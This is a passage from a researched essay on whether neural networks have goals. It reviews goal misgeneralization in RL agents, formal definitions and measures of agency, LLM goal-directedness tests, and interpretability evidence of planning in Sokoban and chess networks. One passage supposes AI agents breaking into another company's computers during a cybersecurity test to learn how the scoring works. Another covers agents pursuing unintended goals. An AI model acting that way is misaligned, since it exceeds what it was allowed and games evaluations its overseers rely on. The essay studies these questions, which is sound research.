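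Butlin applies this to neural networks, because training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes the others. An attention layer that carries out gradient steps would then have a function, but that function would probably not be to minimize L. Training kept the layer's weights because they improved the prediction for the query, and reducing the error on the examples was only a means to that. When the targets are noisy, minimizing the error on the examples can make the prediction for the query worse. Akyürek and colleagues found that their networks then behaved like ridge regression, which leaves a larger error on the examples than least squares does. Even a clear function wouldn't establish a goal, as Butlin also stresses, because a heart has a function but is not an agent.

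### Learning what actions lead to

According to Butlin, a system has goals only if its learning was sensitive to the consequences of its outputs. AlexNet learned from images paired with their correct labels. Its answer to one image had no effect on which image came next, so it could not have learned to give one answer for the sake of a later one. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards instead of correct labels, and its outputs affect its later inputs.

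Suppose a game starts with two doors. The left door gives 1 point and ends the game. The right door gives nothing but leads to a room with a button worth 10 points. Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate of the points that will follow from each action. After every action, it moves that estimate toward

reward + γ × (best estimate in the new situation),

where γ, here 0.9, makes later points count slightly less. Let all the estimates start at 0 and move halfway each time. When the system first takes the right door and presses the button, only the estimate for the button changes, from 0 to 5. The second time, the estimate for the right door rises to half of 0.9 × 5, or 2.25, which is more than the left door can ever offer. The system now takes the right door because of what the door leads to.

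DQN, a network that reached human-level scores on Atari video games, learned by this method, and Butlin counts it as an agent. A program that plans with a model supplied by its programmers does not count, because it has not learned. A chess engine with hand-written scoring would therefore fail the test, while AlphaZero would presumably pass. Networks trained only to predict the next word fail for the same reason as AlexNet, since their outputs during training did not affect their later inputs, even though each word they produce when writing a long text becomes part of the next input. The argument does not cover language models trained further by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps.

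The obvious objection to Butlin's account is that a system's history seems irrelevant to what it is like now. Someone could train a second network, by supervised learning, to copy DQN's recorded behavior. Butlin accepts the implication that DQN has a goal and the copy has none, even if they make the same moves. The reply is that DQN is hard to distinguish from AlexNet using only what happens just before an output, since neither does much reasoning at that point.

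*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defends a theory of the kind Butlin rejects. It defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. The hand-written chess engine would count as an agent under this definition, but DQN might not, because it estimates the value of its actions without predicting the situations they lead to. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) also gives a role to modeling outcomes, arguing that learned systems that search forward with a model of their surroundings are capable of a further form of agency, which we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

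These theories disagree about the chess engine and DQN, but neither attributes a goal to a layer just because it fits a line to its prompt. Butlin's theory has another difficulty if we want to use goals to predict behavior. It identifies a system's goal through the reward that the learning process promoted, but a system can learn from one reward while its behavior is directed at something else.

### Running past the coin

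*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard demonstration, a CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. On Butlin's account, the agent's goal would be the reward for reaching coins, since nothing else was rewarded. That makes sense as a standard for judging the agent, but it was wrong as a prediction of what the agent would do. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when a system remains capable in new situations but appears to optimize a different reward from the one in training.

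Even the description "it wants to reach the end" was ambiguous. CoinRun levels end at a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. The network also had a second part, the critic, which learned to estimate future reward and guided the training of the part that chose the moves. The critic's values were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the coin had no clear effect on them. So the network contained two substitutes for the coin, moving right and being near the wall, and using the critic's values to predict the agent's behavior would have given the wrong answer.

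In another experiment, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way for keys it could not use, as if it had learned to value keys for themselves and not just for opening chests.

In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the usual training did not seek out the coin, even though it picked up the coin in 59% of levels where the coin had been moved. The baseline agent picked it up in 55.5%, and the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

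A little variety in training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare cases matter. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese in a maze and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 995 of 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns at least 0.995 on average. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may stop at this policy. They prove more generally that when the share of training levels that distinguish two goals is no larger than the shortfall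 allowed in training, some acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal, although training may not produce that policy.

One remedy is to keep training the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent that ignores the cheese then trains on many mazes where the cheese is not in its usual place. The ideal form of this method provably prevents the failure. In experiments, existing versions reduced the failure but did not always eliminate it. The method also needs a reward that is still correct in the unusual levels.

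In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied 108 agents and found that agents can have stable preferences they weren't trained to have. They trained each agent to reach one colored shape in a maze, or first one and then another, then let it choose between pairs of objects, including unfamiliar ones. For each agent, they gave every object a score, scaled so that the agent would choose an object over one scoring a point lower about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

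This is a much better reason to speak of a goal than the doorbell's imaginary environment, because the scores predict choices that weren't used to fit them. But we could not have inferred these preferences from the final reward alone, because agents kept valuing features of their first target after training on the second. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the training order could change the result considerably. Shape usually mattered more than color, but in one of Langosco's mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So it is risky to apply a rule about what agents will value in one kind of network and task to another.

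None of these experiments shows an optimizer inside the agent. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. The CoinRun agent is therefore the reverse of the line-fitting routine. Its behavior is directed at a place in the level, which it reaches even when the obstacles are new, but nobody has shown that it searches for ways to get there.

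Systematic behavior outside training can also have a simpler explanation than a goal. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions in either of two roles. "Alice" answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. At first the model took each role about half the time. The researchers then rewarded only correct answers to A questions. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions differed only in their labels.

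The reward had made one of two existing rules more likely, and that rule happened to include refusing. Somebody who saw only the finished model might say that it had acquired the goal of avoiding B questions. The researchers built in both rules, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training works like this. But the difference between the two explanations would matter if, for example, the software discarded every refusal. A model with the goal of avoiding B questions might then try giving vague answers, and we have no reason to expect that from "Alice".

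## Behavioral definitions of agency

If a goal and a fixed rule predict different behavior in some situation, as with the model that refused B questions, an observer can choose between them without examining the network's internals. Several definitions of agency are likewise based on how well a goal accounts for what a system does, or would do if circumstances changed. They make no claim about search or inner objectives, so applying them does not require premises 1 and 2.

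### Real patterns

Most of these definitions draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting a system's behavior. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the system's physical makeup. In the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. People do this when they play against a chess program, because they can't follow the electronics. For Dennett, any system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably across a wide range of situations has beliefs and desires.

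In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett replied to the objection that goals are unreal if they are just a convenient way of predicting something, since they would then seem to be facts about the person doing the predicting. He argued that a pattern in data is real if the data can be described more efficiently than by a complete list, whether or not anybody has noticed the pattern. For example, a row of 1,000 squares might alternate between black and white, except for ten errors. A list of the colors takes 1,000 bits. The rule "alternating" plus the positions of the errors takes little more than 100, so the alternation is a real pattern in the row even if nobody notices it.

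Dennett had made a similar point with imaginary Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone, including how the broker's fingers will move while dialing to place an order for shares. But if the Martians don't see that many other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern too.

This reply leaves goals partly indefinite. One observer may describe the row with a simple rule that makes many errors, while another uses a complicated rule that makes few. Dennett accepted that when two such descriptions predict about equally well, there may be no further fact about which is right.

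### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation. It calls a system a device if we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it optimizes. Physics is a simpler description of a falling stone than a desire to reach the ground, because the desire would not explain why the stone follows a parabola. For a thermostat, the rule "start heating when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is purely reactive when used without search, but "it wants to win at Go" is still a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

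If both hypotheses are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / (P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)).

The agent and device hypotheses each cover many possibilities. In the experiments, a triangle moves through a grid that contains four colored balloons. If the triangle is an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes one of the best steps toward it, with an unknown error rate. If it is a device, it reacts only to its last move and the contents of the square ahead. These combine into 24 situations, which allow about 10¹⁴ possible rules.

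Suppose the triangle is already moving right along an open corridor and takes ten more steps to the right, where only the magenta balloon lies. An agent heading for that balloon would do this with probability 1/11, averaged over all error rates. The chance that magenta is its goal is 1/4, so the probability of the ten steps under the agent hypothesis is 1/44. A device would be in the same situation at each of the ten steps, and averaging over its possible rules gives a probability of 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 286/330, or about 0.87.

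In the experiments, the triangle's direct walk to the magenta balloon was about 900 times more probable under the agent hypothesis than under the device hypothesis. The agent hypothesis also fit better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. When the triangle ran in circles or turned at every wall, the device hypothesis fit better by a factor of more than ten million. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then switched to another counted as an agent only if the agent hypothesis allowed its goal to change.

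These results depend on which goals and rules the observer considers. If the observer considered 36 more possible goals, none of them to the right, the ten steps would have a probability of 1/440 under the agent hypothesis, and the probability that the system is an agent would fall to 0.39. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their probabilities subjective.

Considering every possible rule doesn't remove the dependence. If we ignore computing time, a short fixed program can turn any goal into behavior, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners, so a device description is never much longer than an agent description of the same behavior. Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening this effect by penalizing descriptions that take a long time to compute.

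### A mouse on ice

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau's method relies only on what a system actually does, so it may classify accidental success as agency. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly will block the water as well as anything could. They also point out that if a system makes only one choice between two options, its behavior is already too short for any goal to compress.

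"Discovering Agents" proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A company would probably qualify, because it would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

"Discovering Agents" uses as its main example a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four, going left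 becomes the better choice, and a mouse that wants cheese will switch once it has learned about the change.

Two further tests identify what the mouse wants. In the first, we make the cheese equally easy to get from either side. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. In the second, we make the mouse's choice have no effect on anything. An agent should then stop adjusting its choice to where the cheese is, because adjusting no longer achieves anything. This test separates a response made for its effects from one that some mechanism produces regardless of its effects.

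A thermostat fails the main test because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If its heater is replaced with a cooler, it will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process does pass. Kenton and colleagues treat most networks trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. After training, the weights are fixed and the network keeps its old policy when the effects of its actions change, but training with the new effects would have produced a different policy. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

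A network with fixed weights can still adapt, however. If a language model reads that two of its commands have been swapped and compensates by swapping them in its own actions, it has adapted without retraining. The test therefore has to specify what information the system can get about the change.

### How much better than chance

The tests so far give a yes or no, or a probability. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how goal-directed a system is. The measure is how much better we can predict the system's actions by assuming it is pursuing a given goal than by guessing at random.

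To make the comparison, we need to know what somebody with the goal would do, including somebody who pursues it badly. Let the utility U be a number that says how good each outcome is. Among all policies that achieve a given average utility, MacDermott and colleagues choose the most random one, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. For a single decision, this policy gives action d the probability

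p_β(d) = exp(β × U(d)) / (sum of exp(β × U) over all actions).

Here β measures competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy approaches always taking the best action. The goal-directedness of a policy π toward U is then

MEG_U(π) = max over β of the average of [log p_β(d) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of possible actions and the average is over the actions that π actually takes. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. When there are several decisions, their contributions add up.

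Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. Let U be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The model that fits best also gives "toward" a probability of 0.8, which requires β = log 2, or about 0.69. Its average log probability is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

A random guess scores log ½ = −0.69, so the goal-directedness is 0.19 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A model that predicted 90% instead would score only 0.15 above chance. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, we can predict its choice perfectly, and the goal-directedness is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the highest possible for a single choice between two options.

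A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues consider this reasonable for a measure of whether a result is an accident, and say one could instead give such mice a negative score.

The measure is provably zero for any outcome the system can't affect. It is also provably at least as high for an earlier outcome as for a later one if all of the agent's influence on the later outcome runs through the earlier one. For example, an agent that is goal-directed toward an outcome next week, and can influence it only through an outcome tomorrow, must also be goal-directed toward tomorrow's outcome. This helps if we can't wait a week, but it means that the measure, unlike the test with the ice, does not distinguish ends from means.

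One experiment enlarged the target area in a small grid from one square to four squares along each of two edges. The best policy then scored lower on goal-directedness toward the official reward, because success had become easier and so was weaker evidence that the policy was pursuing that reward. When a neural network searched for the utility that best predicted the policy's moves, the score stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest part of the target area, so a narrower goal explained its moves better than the official one.

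If the utility can depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for doing exactly what it does, much as every such policy is optimal for some goal in the doorbell construction. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring only goals about outcomes, not actions. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would be uninformative.

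### One measurement per block

A low score on any of these measures may reflect lack of ability rather than lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal, and calculate it as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its capabilities − random result).

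Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random towers average 15 centimeters, the model's towers average 17, and they would average 18 if the model made full use of its ability to measure blocks. The model scores 2/3 because it achieved 2 of the 3 centimeters it could have gained over random towers. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

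The researchers gave language models a simulated table with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error, typically 10%. To estimate a model's capability, they first asked it only to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers by adding such errors to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks required dividing the blocks into two towers of similar height, and building those towers. During building, 20% of actions went wrong at random, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia appeared 20% of the time.

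They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each one 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most did not make full use of their capabilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, and three of the readings were 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 centimeters. Errors of about a centimeter are normal at that height, so these readings barely show which block is tallest. The model wrote that it should probably measure again, but it built the towers without doing so, and they were poor.

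Long prompts were not the main explanation. Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation than when they attempted the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked similarly across tasks, and the ranking roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests the score measures something fairly stable about a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. All eight models are long out of date, so the ranking matters less now than the method.

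Everitt and colleagues measured only effort toward the goal in the prompt. A model that stopped taking measurements early might have had another goal, such as finishing quickly, which its developers may have trained into it.

### What the definitions imply for the regression network

None of these papers discusses the transformers that learn regression from their prompts, but we can apply the papers' definitions to them. In the earlier example, the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the query is 3. A single layer that takes one gradient step predicts 2.4, while deeper networks come close to the least-squares answer, 4.8.

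Under Orseau's approach, the single layer is a device. A short formula gives 2.4 exactly, whereas an agent that wanted accurate predictions would usually answer closer to 4.8, so to treat the layer as an agent we would have to assume that it constantly makes errors. For the deeper network, the choice between device and agent is about as close as it is for the thermostat, because "it applies the least-squares formula" and "it wants to predict accurately and reasons well" are similarly short descriptions and predict similar answers.

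Under Kenton's definition, the trained network is not an agent. If somebody reversed the sign of every prediction before grading it, the network would still output 4.8, although −4.8 would now score better. The network does change its predictions when the examples in the prompt follow a different rule, but it would make the same change if nobody used or graded its predictions, so it does not make the change because of the effects. The training process, by contrast, would adapt to the reversed sign, and would learn nothing if predictions had no effect on the loss. The training process together with the network therefore counts as an agent.

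MacDermott's measure requires us to specify an outcome. Because the network's prediction can't change the inner objective L, its goal-directedness toward L is zero. Its goal-directedness toward accurate predictions can be high. If the network, or a pocket calculator, chose between two candidate answers and picked the more accurate one 80% of the time, it would score 0.19, the same as the mouse.

The network gets the top score on Everitt's measure almost automatically, because it has only one task and nobody has found a way to make it fit lines better in isolation than it does in that task. The measure assumes that the system has been given a goal and rates how fully the system uses its abilities to pursue that goal, so a high score is not evidence that the system is an agent.

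These conclusions differ, but none supports premise 3. Accurate prediction is the only goal that any of the definitions makes plausible, and it is close to what training rewarded. An observer could attribute that goal without knowing whether the network uses gradient descent, Newton's method or a formula.

### Wanting cheese

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system, so it depends on the model as much as on the system.

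Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections use extreme cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse searching for it looks the same as one that wanders about. If we replace the cheese with a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, every path again leads to the same result. MacDermott's measure gives zero in both cases. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that zero is also the highest possible score in these cases, so all behaviors count as equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence, and warn that a lack of evidence does not show a lack of goal-directedness, so a score of zero in a maze without cheese does not rule out that the mouse wants cheese.

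The problem of granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It may want the cheese now or want to have it for later. We can test some of these possibilities, for example by offering cream cheese, but there will always be finer distinctions we haven't tested. Dennett could accept this, because he thinks there need be no fact about which of two equally predictive goals is right. In practice, we only have to distinguish goals that lead to different behavior in situations we care about. That can still be hard, as it was with the CoinRun agent, because we may not know those situations in advance.

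Other agents complicate the calculation. Suppose two mice compete for one piece of cheese, and the first walks away from it. The second has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first expects the second to do. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation needed to work this out grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This makes exact measurement impractical in many real settings, but it doesn't show that the mice lack goals. An experimenter can sometimes avoid the problem by fixing one mouse's behavior and studying the other.

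To test whether goals can be found inside networks, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained linear and nonlinear classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because so many different settings of the weights accomplish the same thing.

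The result is too weak to support that conclusion. Raw weights are poor evidence of a network's task, because many networks that compute the same function have very different weights. For example, we can arrange ten hidden units in about 3.6 million orders without changing any output. Researchers usually apply probes to activations instead. The experiment also doesn't undermine behavioral definitions. If the two tasks require different answers to the same inputs, we can identify a network's task by running it on those inputs.

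Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating the measures as useful heuristics, provided that researchers state the assumptions behind them. They would prefer to watch systems in realistic simulations without first deciding what the goals are. But someone who uses a simulation to predict behavior elsewhere still has to decide which features of the behavior will carry over, and that the system has a particular goal is one hypothesis about this.

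### Two world models and one set of data

Even if we know a system's goals exactly, we may not be able to predict what it will do next from its past behavior. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for a system that always chooses the action that is best according to its own model of the world. The proof assumes that this model is correct about the effects of every action in the training environment.

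In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, with the goal of maximizing the number of patients who recover. In the training data, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Half of these patients recover with A, and all recover with B. Now another drug gives every patient that blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose?

The data don't settle this, because nobody has observed the other 60% of patients at that blood pressure. If A helps none of them, 20% of all patients will recover with A, and if it helps them all, 80% will. For B, the range is 40% to 100%. One world model that fits all the data predicts recovery rates of 20% for A and 80% for B. Another predicts 80% for A and 40% for B. An AI with the first model will choose B, and one with the second will choose A, although both have the same goal and behaved identically in training.

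Such predictions are sometimes possible. If 80% of patients had this blood pressure anyway, and a quarter of those recovered with A and all of them with B, the ranges would be 20% to 40% for A and 80% to 100% for B, so we could be sure that the AI would choose B. Predictions are easier when the new conditions were already common in training, which the theorems of Bellot and colleagues make precise. Data from other environments, in which somebody has changed some of the relevant conditions, can narrow the ranges further. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and not what, no amount of earlier data rules out either treatment.

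We can learn less from past behavior if the AI wants something slightly different from recovery. Suppose each recovery has at least a 90% chance of also counting as a success by the AI's own standard. In the original example, the AI's expected advantage for B over A could be as low as −0.4 if it wanted recovery itself. Under this weaker assumption, the advantage could be as low as −0.64. With no known link between recovery and the AI's standard, it could be as low as −1, and we learn nothing from past behavior.

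These results limit what we can infer from watching a system much more than what we can learn by experiment. For example, we could give the AI simulated patients who take the second drug, then observe which treatment it chooses. Such tests only work for situations that somebody has thought of and can simulate convincingly. Bellot and colleagues conclude that people should try to infer or design an AI's world model, and Arghal and colleagues cite such limits as a reason to add evidence from inside the network.

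The theorems show that a goal predicts behavior only in combination with beliefs. An AI that chooses the worse treatment in a new hospital may still want every patient to recover but be mistaken about the drug. The theorems are not an argument against attributing goals, since the AI in the example has one by assumption.

### Language models as authors

The philosophical view closest to these definitions is interpretationism, which says that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply this view to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They start from a rival view they call bibliotechnism, which says that language models are cultural technologies like photocopiers or printing presses, able to pass on content but not create it. A simple objection to bibliotechnism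 is that models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald reply that new text can inherit its meaning from the human text it is based on.

New names are harder to explain. Suppose a language model finds an error in a program, calls it "the Tuesday bug", and keeps using that name for the rest of the conversation. The name refers to this error, though no human author ever used it that way. This is easy to explain if the model intended to refer to the error, and an interpretationist can say that it did. Lederman and Mahowald stress that such an intention requires neither consciousness nor great intelligence, since interpretationism allows even very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires.

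That makes the conclusion easier to accept but also less informative. Saying that a model intended to name a bug means that this hypothesis explains what it wrote. It doesn't imply that the model has lasting goals or would pursue them when blocked. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein use a broader standard and examine both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

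Investigators can still test an explanation of this kind. Suppose AI agents break into another company's computers during a cybersecurity test, and investigators conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. If they are right, agents should be less inclined to attack when researchers tell them how the scoring works.

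## Evidence from inside networks that plan

A system that plans ahead and a system with many good habits can make the same moves, so behavioral tests often fail to distinguish them. But a planner has to work out later moves before it makes the first one, and this should leave traces in its activations. Researchers have looked for these traces in game-playing networks and language models. In the most convincing experiments, they also changed the plan they had found and checked whether the network's behavior changed with it.

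### Routes in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, without giving it a search procedure or a model of the game. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move and keeps its activations from one move to the next. Guez and colleagues found that it solved more levels when they made it wait before its first move, and argued that it used the time to plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network and reported in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that six waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7%.

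Extra time might also help a network that has no plan, so *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for the plan itself. Each layer of the network has 32 activations for each square of the board. From these activations, a linear probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. A second probe did the same for the agent's own steps. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes that received only the raw board did much worse, so the probes that used activations were not simply solving the puzzle themselves.

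When the agent had to wait for five steps, the arrows came to match its later moves more closely. In some levels, they first traced an obvious but blocked route, then a longer one that worked.

To find out whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to the same place. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations along the short route, and its vector for the direction of the first step to the activations at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In the third layer, this worked in 98.8% of levels for the agent's own route and in 80.6% for a box's route. Random vectors of the same size worked in 27.8% and 4.1%. The 27.8% is an average over random vectors whose results varied widely, presumably because some disturbances on the short route are enough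 to make the agent avoid it.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on about 24,000 positions from standard difficult levels. They changed the activations just enough to change a probe's output and counted how often the agent's behavior changed to match. The F1 score here measures the probe's own accuracy, balancing misses against false alarms, and is 100 for a perfect probe.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
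|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The network often did not act on edits that would have left a box stuck. To allow for this, the best-case figure counts a position as a success if any of the alternatives tried there works.

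A common objection to probes is that they find information the network does not use. The edits show that the network does use the boxes' directions. The objection seems right for the next box, since a probe could predict it fairly well but editing it hardly ever changed anything. Editing the next target, the closest thing to a goal in the table, had the smallest effect. So these experiments located a plan but not the goal that the plan serves.

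Some of the results suggest a goal, however. When the researchers imposed a bad plan and then stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it, as we would expect if the route were only a means to a goal. But each edit covered only one square at a time, so the other squares still held information about the old plan, and the network may have recovered that plan from them.

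The agent also sometimes stalled early in a level by walking in a circle without touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points with every step. Forcing it to wait for six steps eliminated about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent made the same next 30 moves or more as it had after the circle in at least 60% of levels. Training seems to have favored circling because it gave the agent time to improve its plan.

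### How the routes form

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later explained much of the planning from the weights. They didn't need a probe, because many of the network's channels, which each hold one number per square, already represented a direction of movement. Clearing what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while clearing the same number of randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

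The weights between these channels build the routes. Some of them start a route next to each box and each target. Others extend these routes a few squares at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target, until they meet. Walls contribute negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left. After the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

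If a route grows by one square at each end every time the network runs through its layers, a route of six squares is complete after three runs and one of ten squares after five. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the network completes it first, although the network does not seem to store the length of either. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

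This is a mechanistic match, because altering the network's internal states had the effects that the algorithm predicts. The researchers derived the algorithm from this network, so a good fit is to be expected, but the algorithm also led to new predictions. If the extension weights hold long routes together, strengthening them should help on bigger boards. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 allowed the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 level. Four other networks trained from different starting points also had the same kinds of weights. Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers could not identify from raw weights which task a network had learned, but weights are evidently easier to interpret once researchers know what the activations represent.

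Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They do not regard transformers that fit lines to data in their prompts as agentic. In their view, the strength of a path channel works like an estimate of how good a move is, but differs from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty for each step.

Their case is much better than the one for the regression networks. The network builds competing candidates and selects between them using a quantity it computes, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer. The 2024 paper reported no representation of a plan's value and expressed doubt, with low confidence, that the network searches at all, but the discovery of competing routes greatly weakens that doubt. It is less clear that the network represents its objective. The path channels score ways of getting a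 box to a target, and the importance of targets is built into the weights that start a route from each of them. Editing these channels changed how boxes reached targets, but a test of the goal would have to make the network push boxes somewhere other than the targets.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines hand-written search with a network that proposes moves. The network is a transformer with about 109 million weights, and it plays well even without the search. It treats each square as an input position, as a language model treats each token. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network considers future moves in a single forward pass.

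In one chess puzzle, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black's pawn has to take it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they found a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected the strong network's choice but had little effect on the weaker one's. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. Copying the activations at the square of the third move (h4 in the example) in one of the middle layers reduced the log odds of the right move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the square of the first move, the most influential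 of the other squares had an average effect of only 0.55.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights.

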